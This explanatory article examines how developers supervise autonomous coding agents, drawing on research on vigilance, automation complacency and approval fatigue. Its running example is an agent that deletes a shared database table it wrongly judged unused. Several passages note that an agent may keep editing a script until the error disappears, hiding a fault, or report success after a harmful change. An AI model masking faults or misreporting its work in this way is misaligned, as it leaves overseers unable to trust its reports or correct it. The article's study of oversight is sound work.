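# How people supervise autonomous coding agents: alerts, attention and when to intervene

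## What does supervising a coding agent involve?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly choosing and taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. Its supervisor is the person responsible for it while it runs, usually a developer. Earlier AI coding tools finished the line that a developer was typing, or produced a block of code to copy. An agent works by itself for minutes or hours, so the developer's job becomes deciding what it may do, when to check on it and whether to accept the result. Engineers have studied jobs like this since at least the 1960s, in settings such as spacecraft, power plants and undersea vehicles, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that research.

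### From instruction to finished change

A session is one continuous piece of work by one agent, and it starts with a written instruction. The software around the model sends it the instruction and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model replies with text that can include a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out a single action. The software runs the action and adds the result, such as the file's contents or an error message, to the model's next input. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, usually with a summary of the finished change. The record of these steps, calls and results is the trace. Because the model only requests actions and ordinary software performs them, a person or a program can refuse a request before the action runs.

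Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how a shared company database stores customer addresses. This kind of job, called a migration, changes the database's structure and moves the existing records into it. The session lasts 90 minutes and takes about 200 tool calls. The agent reads the relevant code, writes a migration script, tries it on a copy of the data, gets errors and edits the script. In minute 55 it lists the tables in the shared database, and one looks unused. The agent searches the project's code and finds no mention of the table, so its next tool call is a command to delete it. But the finance team reads that table every night, using a program whose code is in a different project.

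The supervisor could look before the work starts, at each tool call, during the run, or at the end. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has controls for the first two. Before the work starts, a developer can write a rule that blocks certain commands, or use plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes changes but cannot edit the source code until the developer approves the plan. A rule would protect the finance team's table if the developer had thought to write one, but reviewing the plan probably would not, since the agent came across the table only in minute 55.

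The usual control over a single tool call is the permission prompt, a request for the supervisor to allow or refuse the call before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not before simple reads. If half of the migration's 200 calls only read, the developer answers about 100 prompts, a little more than one a minute, and one of them is for the deletion. In recent versions, terminal and VS Code sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. Its default rules block production migrations. They also block the deletion of stored data that the agent did not create in that session, unless the developer named what to delete. These rules should catch the deletion command, though Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

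What a developer sees during the run depends on when they look. At minute 50 the trace shows nothing wrong, and at minute 60 the table is gone. At the end, the developer reads the changed lines of code and the test results, but these may not reveal the loss. The agent deleted the table with a command, so the deletion does not appear in the code files, and the project's tests do not cover the finance team's program. The developer would find out only by reading the full trace, or a summary that happens to mention the deletion, and would then have to restore the table from a backup.

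### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traced the term to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then give the manager a summary of what happened.

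Under the report's strict definition, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it, while the computer senses its surroundings and acts on them. Under the looser definition, the computer only has to turn a command into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback. A coding agent meets the strict definition because, when a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and shapes the next tool call with no person in between. A chatbot that writes one function and stops meets only the looser definition.

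Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which the workshop report set out as a cycle.

| Function | What the supervisor does | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals and subgoals, and decides what to hand over | Decides on the new address structure, and that other teams' programs must keep working |
| Instruct | Puts the plan into a form the computer can carry out | Writes the request and any rules about forbidden commands |
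| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Opens the trace, reads a few steps, corrects a detail |
| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency | Stops the agent before the deletion runs |
| Learn | Takes from experience whatever will improve the next plan | Notes for future sessions that finance reads this database |

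The functions run at different speeds. Feedback within monitoring is almost immediate, an intervention followed by new instructions takes longer, and a lesson reaches the next plan only after a long delay. That delay matters for rare mistakes, because a developer usually writes a rule like the one that would have protected the table only after losing a table.

Supervision requires information to travel in both directions. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes how people direct robots from a distance. The supervisor gives the robot goals, constraints, plans and assumptions, among other things. The robot reports its accomplishments and difficulties, and provides raw sensor data on request. Similarly, a coding agent sends a summary without being asked, but the developer has to open the trace. In the migration, the agent didn't report any difficulty with the assumption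 that nobody else used the leftover table, because its search found nothing to suggest one.

### Which parts of the job the agent takes over

Supervisory control describes the person's role, and the usual reference for the machine's role is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It offers a framework as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a weather radar automates much of the first stage and leaves the choice of route to the pilot.

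A coding agent automates all four stages. In the migration, it acquired information by listing the tables and searching the code. It analysed that information when it took "no mention in this project" to mean "not in use". The third stage was choosing the delete command, and the fourth was running it. A permission prompt puts a person back between those last two stages. Approving a plan also involves a person in choosing the action, but for the whole task at once and before most of the information has arrived.

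In these terms, the prompt gives the developer little help in judging the deletion. The agent went wrong in the first two stages, when it searched one project and assumed that was enough. The prompt shows the product of the third stage, a short command that is valid as a command. To judge it, the developer has to redo some of the information gathering and analysis that the agent was supposed to take over, for instance by asking who reads the table. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Here, the developer's work changes from finding things out to checking whether the agent found out enough.

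The framework fits coding agents imperfectly, because an agent goes through the four stages about 200 times in a session and the stages overlap. Running a test, for example, both carries out an action and acquires information. The framework is still useful for identifying the stage at which a proposed control would involve a person.

### What developers do in practice

These frameworks come from work on cockpits and control rooms. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides evidence about software, from interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

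The first form, *a priori control*, means setting limits and background instructions before giving the agent a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. People chose these controls based on the failures they had experienced or could imagine.

In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, often splitting the task into small pieces that the developer can test one by one. Developers put effort into planning so that they would have less to review and repair later, but they struggled to judge how much to spell out. An agent may not infer, as a colleague would, that a change must also be secure and easy to maintain, but at some point explaining everything takes more effort than the agent saves.

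*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The participants rarely did this, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it ran. When they noticed trouble, it was often from a rough cue, such as an unusually long run.

Developers spent most of the conversation on *post hoc review*, the checking of finished work. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. Another, who was building demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Reviewers complained that they understood code less well when they had not written it, and that they had to reread everything after each round of fixes because the agent might have changed something else.

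The first two forms correspond to planning and instructing in Sheridan's cycle, and real-time monitoring covers monitoring and intervening. Post hoc review doesn't clearly match any stage. The cycle describes plants and vehicles that keep running, whereas an agent delivers a finished product, which these developers relied on inspecting.

Because full inspection is slow, they took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four of them:

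- **Reading the plan in place of the work.** Developers assumed that the agent had done what the plan laid out. In the migration, the deletion was never in the plan.
- **Treating passing tests as proof of correct code.** One participant argued that with fully reliable tests nobody would need to read the code at all. Several others pointed out that the shortcut is only as good as the tests, and the migration's tests stop at the edge of the project.
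- **Skimming.** People glanced over summaries, explanations and lists of functions for anything odd. "Removed unused table" would not look odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One participant shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and took agreement as reassurance, which helps less if both search the same files and miss the same program.

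The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some shortcuts are surely unavoidable, but the interviews can't show that these ones are good enough, because they record only what developers said they did, and nobody counted the errors developers missed.

The study has other limits. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who recruited through personal contacts. All 17 were experienced users at companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The researchers acknowledge that the four forms partly reflect the before-during-after order of their questions. The most important limit for long sessions is that participants usually gave agents small tasks on production software, which one participant said took a few dozen seconds to a minute. The longer runs, of 15 to 25 minutes, came from prototypes and a few heavy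 users. People have little reason to watch a one-minute task, so the study doesn't show what the same participants would do during a 90-minute migration.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

A supervisor who doesn't watch the whole run needs something to bring them back at the right moment. An alert is any message meant to draw the supervisor's attention to a possible problem. Each tool call has four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a real problem and whether the supervisor gets an alert.

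| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** (the command deletes finance's table) | Hit | Miss |
| **No problem** (the command runs a test on the copy) | False alarm | Correct silence |

A hit only alerts the supervisor to the problem, and the supervisor can still approve the work. The table covers whether the alert was right, not how the supervisor responded to it.

How useful an alert is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous or wrong. In the migration, it is one in 200, or 0.5 percent. Suppose a checking program flags 90 percent of dangerous calls and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. Over 100 such sessions, the agent makes 20,000 calls, 100 of them dangerous. The checker flags 90 of the dangerous calls and misses 10, and it also flags 995 of the 19,900 harmless ones. The developer sees 1,085 alerts, of which about one in twelve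 is real. A checker that looks accurate when tested on an even mix of harmless and dangerous calls can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use, because harmless calls are far more common there.

### Why attention runs short

Inspecting everything would spare the developer from choosing what to check, but it would use up much of the time the agent is meant to save. If reading a permission prompt properly takes 20 seconds, a hundred prompts take 33 of the migration's 90 minutes, spread out so that the developer gets little else done in between. Even then, 20 seconds is not long enough to find out who reads a database table. One participant in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that watching and critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Running more agents gives the developer more events to check in the same number of hours.

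Sheridan and Hennessy had come to much the same view of industrial systems. A supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system, and might not be able to absorb it all even with full access, so supervision tends to be intermittent. Handing over the details is efficient while things go normally but a handicap when they go wrong, because the supervisor then has to work out the state of a system whose details they have not been following. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted such systems to supply only the information a decision requires, in the most understandable form, and to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. For the migration, that would mean picking the deletion out of 200 calls and showing with it that another team's program reads the table. The decision depends on that fact, but the agent's search had not found it.

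## Why can't a person simply keep watching?

The developer in the migration could put everything else aside and follow the trace for all 90 minutes. Research on radar watches, visual searches and control rooms gives several reasons to expect that this would catch fewer problems than one might think. Some of these reasons apply to anyone who watches for a long time, and others apply only because the automation usually works.

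### Detection falls with time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. *Workload Transition*, a US National Research Council book, recounts that trained and motivated observers missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist, to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the observer had to report an occasional double step.

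Observers detected fewer double steps after the first half-hour. This tendency to miss more rare events the longer a person watches is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, reproduces curves from three laboratories whose tasks had about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 percent to 75. In the other two, they fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50, after 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

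Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decrement. So a developer who resolves to concentrate harder will probably still be less alert in minute 55, when the agent finds the leftover table.

Psychologists disagree about what declines. Observers who report fewer signals may have become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary event, or they may want more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence an observer requires before reporting a signal.

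Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Sensitivity, or d′, is then about 2.1, assuming the evidence follows normal curves of equal width. An hour later the hit rate has fallen to 65 percent. If only the criterion has moved, the false alarm rate also falls, to about 4 percent. If only sensitivity has dropped, the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent and d′ is about 1.7.

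The conflict dates from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers came to need more evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion), while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers became worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity). In 1979, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues (1995) then analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

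Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many such tasks produce almost no false alarms. A rate near zero can't fall much further, so when observers adopt a stricter criterion, only their hits drop noticeably, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. They asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and mixed in words for other creatures to provoke false alarms. When they compared responses to these two kinds of word alone, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals and found evidence for a shift in criterion, a loss of sensitivity, and lapses, in which the observer fails to respond at all.

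*The vigilance decrement* concludes that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that rejecting all of them goes too far. That seems right on this evidence, and whether a loss is real affects the choice of remedy. Better information about how often faults occur might correct an overly strict criterion for reporting them, but it would do little for someone who has stopped attending.

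### Rare problems are easier to miss

In most watch tasks, the signal is brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these tasks with screening, where an expert examines an image that stays in view until they move on. An agent's trace is more like the image, at least for a developer who scrolls back through it, so experiments on visual search are often a closer comparison than experiments on watch tasks.

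People searching pictures also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures made to resemble baggage scans. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of displays or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

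An airport screening game included much rarer targets. Of its 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players found those ultra-rare items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The migration's one dangerous call in 200, or 0.5 percent, is between those two frequencies.

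People may miss rare targets partly because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who each searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10 percent group. The researchers didn't control whose mind wandered, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between the two groups.

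In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, observers looked for two kinds of target in the same session and missed the rarer kind more often, even though the overall rate of targets stayed the same. Inattention can't easily explain this result either. By analogy, a developer who has corrected a dozen small faults in the migration may be alert and still overlook the one destructive command.

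Simple remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven changes, such as having two people search together or forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also raised false alarms.

These percentages don't transfer directly to reading a trace. People in the laboratory know what a T or a tool looks like. The developer's task is harder, since the deletion looks like an ordinary command and is wrong only because of a program in another project. But a developer also knows that deletions deserve more care than file reads, and can search the trace for them or stop to investigate. The experiments are good evidence that rare problems are easier to miss, but they don't establish how often people supervising agents will miss them.

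### Automation that usually works

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

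After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation alternated in reliability caught about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures. Complacency here seems to have come from dividing limited attention between tasks, and a steady system gave people little reason to check the gauges.

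In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears in both experts and novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also described automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. A developer who approves the deletion because the agent called the table unused makes an error of commission.

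Most developers start an agent so that they can do something else, and doing other work while monitoring produces complacency. Giving up the other work might reduce the complacency, as it did in the flight simulation, but it would leave the developer with a long, quiet watch like the ones Mackworth studied.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. US accident investigators set out the sequence in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

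| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | The automated system takes control of the car |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian, but it never classifies her correctly or predicts her path |
| About 1 second | The operator, who has been looking down towards her phone, looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The system was designed not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and it relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also turned off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

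The investigators ruled out fatigue, substance impairment and inexperience in the operator. They judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They concluded that the probable cause was that she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. They called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. They also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

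The crash is a poor example of a gradual loss of vigilance, because nineteen minutes is shorter than the half-hour in Mackworth's experiments and the distraction lasted the whole trip. One crash also can't show how common such behaviour is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how automation affects where drivers look. But the crash does show how badly a design can fail when it depends on a person noticing in time. A coding agent may leave even less time, because a delete command can finish almost as soon as it appears in the trace.

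### Watching without understanding

A person can look at the right screen and still not understand the situation well enough to act. Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make decisions in a car-navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The help ranged from none to the program making every decision. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

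People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived its basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working through the problem to passively following the automation's solution. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In the migration, a developer might remember every table the agent opened but not know why it classified one of them as unused.

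### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can expand the problems of human operators instead of eliminating them. Her examples came mainly from process plants, such as chemical works, and from flight decks. In her account, designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

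Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner, just when an abnormal situation calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

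Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Someone in manual control remembers their own recent predictions and decisions, and this knowledge takes time to build. Manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

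If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person, the operator cannot check in real time that each decision is correct. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear why that judgement should override the computer's if human judgement was not good enough in the first place. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

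She states the half-hour limit too strictly. In the curves from three laboratories, observers still detected at least half the signals at the end of the watch. Her last step is also weaker for coding agents, because a developer may know things the agent doesn't, such as who else uses the database. Many developers also still write some code themselves, which should slow the loss of skill.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A coding agent can hide a fault in much the same way if it keeps editing a script until the error message disappears.

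### Better routine work, worse recovery

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, which makes it possible to test part of Bainbridge's argument. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, or took over later stages such as choosing an action. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1, then averaged the results.

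| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| The person's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the person | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from a breakdown, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. The evidence on awareness is less consistent. Five of the 11 experiments found that it declined, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

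The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out an action. A coding agent is well within the second category, since it chooses its own commands. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but only two of the six experiments contributed a result on recovery, so there is very little evidence for that figure.

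Rank correlations also show only the direction and consistency of an effect, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much worse a recovery would be. Most participants were students. In a published exchange about this kind of research, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can reliably predict performance in complex systems, which they regard as different in kind from simple ones.

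The recovery measure also matches only some of the ways coding agents fail. It covered breakdowns in which the automation stopped working and the person had to do its task by hand, which resembles an agent getting stuck and leaving a migration half-finished. But an agent that deletes the wrong table keeps working and may report success, so the developer first has to discover that something needs recovering.

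### Agents write faster than people read

Even a perfectly attentive developer would fall behind if they tried to read everything. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, which the paper converts to roughly 5.3 tokens a second. A minute of continuous output would therefore take six to nine minutes to read. For finished code, the paper cites rates of 140 to 200 lines a minute for agents writing and 20 to 40 for a person reading with focus.

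Suppose the migration's agent spends 30 of its 90 minutes writing, at 40 tokens a second, and the rest waiting for commands to finish. It produces 72,000 tokens, which would take nearly four hours to read, not counting the commands' output. This is a rough estimate. Much of a trace is repetition that a developer can skip, but the reading speed is for ordinary prose, and a command or a piece of code may need far more thought than a sentence of the same length.

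Bainbridge argued that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods and works at a speed that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

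## Why do people approve prompts without reading them?

A permission prompt gives the developer as much time as they need to think, because the agent waits for an answer. But in the migration, the prompt for the delete command comes after about 60 harmless ones, and a developer who has clicked "allow" that many times may click again without reading. This is usually called approval fatigue, but tiredness is only one possible cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

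### Habituation, tiredness and choice

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. It affects responses only to the repeated thing and whatever resembles it, so someone who no longer notices a ticking clock still hears the phone ring. A tired person responds less to everything, including the phone. Rest helps with both, so improvement after a break doesn't show which one was the cause. Changing the look of the prompt is a better test, because it should bring back a habituated person's attention but do little for someone who is exhausted.

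A developer may also skip the reading on purpose. At 20 seconds a prompt, reading all 100 prompts takes 33 minutes per migration. If one migration in 20 includes a dangerous command, that is about 11 hours of reading per dangerous command. Skipping the reading makes sense if a mistake means spending two hours restoring a backup, but not if the company would lose a month of financial records. Few developers do this calculation, but after hundreds of harmless prompts they have learned that they rarely find a problem by reading.

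*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of browser security warnings, makes a similar distinction. Some people click past a warning without reading or understanding it, while others make an informed decision that the warning is mistaken or their computer is safe. The click is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

### Permissions on phones

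In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as reading the user's contacts, on the last page before installation. The user could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people used this list, in an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. The laboratory participants found and installed a coupon app on their own phones, talking through their choices. They did not know that the researchers were interested in security.

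Among 24 of these participants, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten were unaware that the page listed them. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked during their last installation. Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they had stopped reading it. One participant had worried about apps that asked for her location, but stopped worrying because so many did. About 90 percent of apps displayed permission warnings, so habituation is a plausible explanation for these people, but it is a poor explanation for those who had never noticed the list, two of whom thought the page contained legal terms.

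Many people would have gained little from reading the prompts. In a survey about what particular app permissions allowed, only 8 of 302 respondents got all three of their questions right. Those who said they had looked at permissions averaged 30 percent correct, and the rest averaged 19 percent. One permission, which let an app place phone calls, appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew what it did.

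### Browser warnings

People don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt counted how often people clicked past each kind of browser warning, using data that Firefox and Chrome had collected from volunteers in 2013. The data covered more than 25 million warnings. One kind, the certificate warning, means that the browser could not confirm a website's identity.

| Warning | Clicked past in Firefox | Clicked past in Chrome |
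|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right. They were more likely to click past certificate warnings, which often came from harmless sites with faulty settings. Habituation could explain this difference, but people could equally have been responding reasonably to unreliable warnings.

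Decision times give a better hint of habituation. In Chrome, the most common certificate error accounted for 56 percent of certificate warnings, and people clicked past 82 percent of those, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18 percent of warnings, and people clicked past 57 percent of those, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but the errors differed in more than frequency. An expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so the warning may be more surprising.

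Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter people. Getting past Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of people who made the first two also made the third. Technical skill did not guarantee caution either. Linux users, who the researchers assumed were more technical, clicked past 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users. For Chrome's malware warnings, however, Windows users had the higher rate.

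### Habituation in the brain and over weeks

Another group, mainly at Brigham Young University, measured habituation more directly with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In a 2014 paper, Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as people saw the same warnings repeatedly, and fell less sharply for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that people habituate because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

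The researchers then designed polymorphic warnings, whose appearance keeps changing. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) tested them with brain scans and recordings of mouse movements. Visual activity in the brain dropped sharply by the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). People habituated much less to the changing warnings than to static ones. Tiredness can't easily explain that difference, because a tired person should respond weakly to both kinds.

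*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured people's attention to warnings over a five-day week. Attention fell each day and recovered only partly before the next. In a separate three-week experiment, people downloading Android apps heeded standard permission warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower for warnings that changed their appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that changing the warnings' appearance improved attention and adherence by 20 percent.

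The brain scans are limited evidence about prompts. Some samples were small, with 25 people in the experiment described in *From Warning to Wallpaper*. Less visual activity also doesn't prove that someone failed to take in the message, since a familiar picture may need less processing. Temple University (2017), summarising a talk on this research, says habituation isn't necessarily bad, because the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. The three-week experiment is stronger evidence for the practical problem because it measured what people did.

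Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different way of responding. A prompt to delete a table usually has the same box and buttons as a prompt to run a test. Giving the deletion its own design might help, but only if the software can already tell which commands are dangerous. Changing the look of all 100 prompts wouldn't require the software to tell them apart, but the developer would still have 100 prompts to read.

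### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people click reflexively. The rate alone can't support that conclusion. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were dangerous, developers who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99 percent.

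| How the developer responds | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every dangerous command and nothing else | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Also refuses some harmless commands, to steer the agent | 100 | 200 | 97% |
| Refuses some harmless commands and misses every dangerous one | 0 | 300 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer would approve more than 97 percent of prompts, and two developers could have the same approval rate even if one caught every dangerous command and the other caught none. To distinguish them, we need to know how often each refuses dangerous commands.

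The approval rate also depends on which requests the software counts. Akhawe and Felt describe a person who leaves one suspicious website and visits a second one nine times. Firefox remembered the first decision to proceed, so it would record one approval and one refusal, or 50 percent. Chrome asked again on every visit and would record 90 percent for the same behaviour. A coding agent that asks about every test run will also collect more approvals than one that remembers the first answer.

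Anthropic adds that users reject proposed plans much more often than single commands. This may be because people read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people approve a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told only that this was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

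The testers refused the planted command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers had refused.

With this many testers, chance could plausibly move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. But Anthropic published the figure in the announcement that made automated review the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that automated review would still let through 11 percent of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in what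 an agent reads.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not in their own code. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers protecting a real company database would probably refuse more than 13.6 percent. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Developers might catch fewer commands that look routine, like the deletion in the migration.

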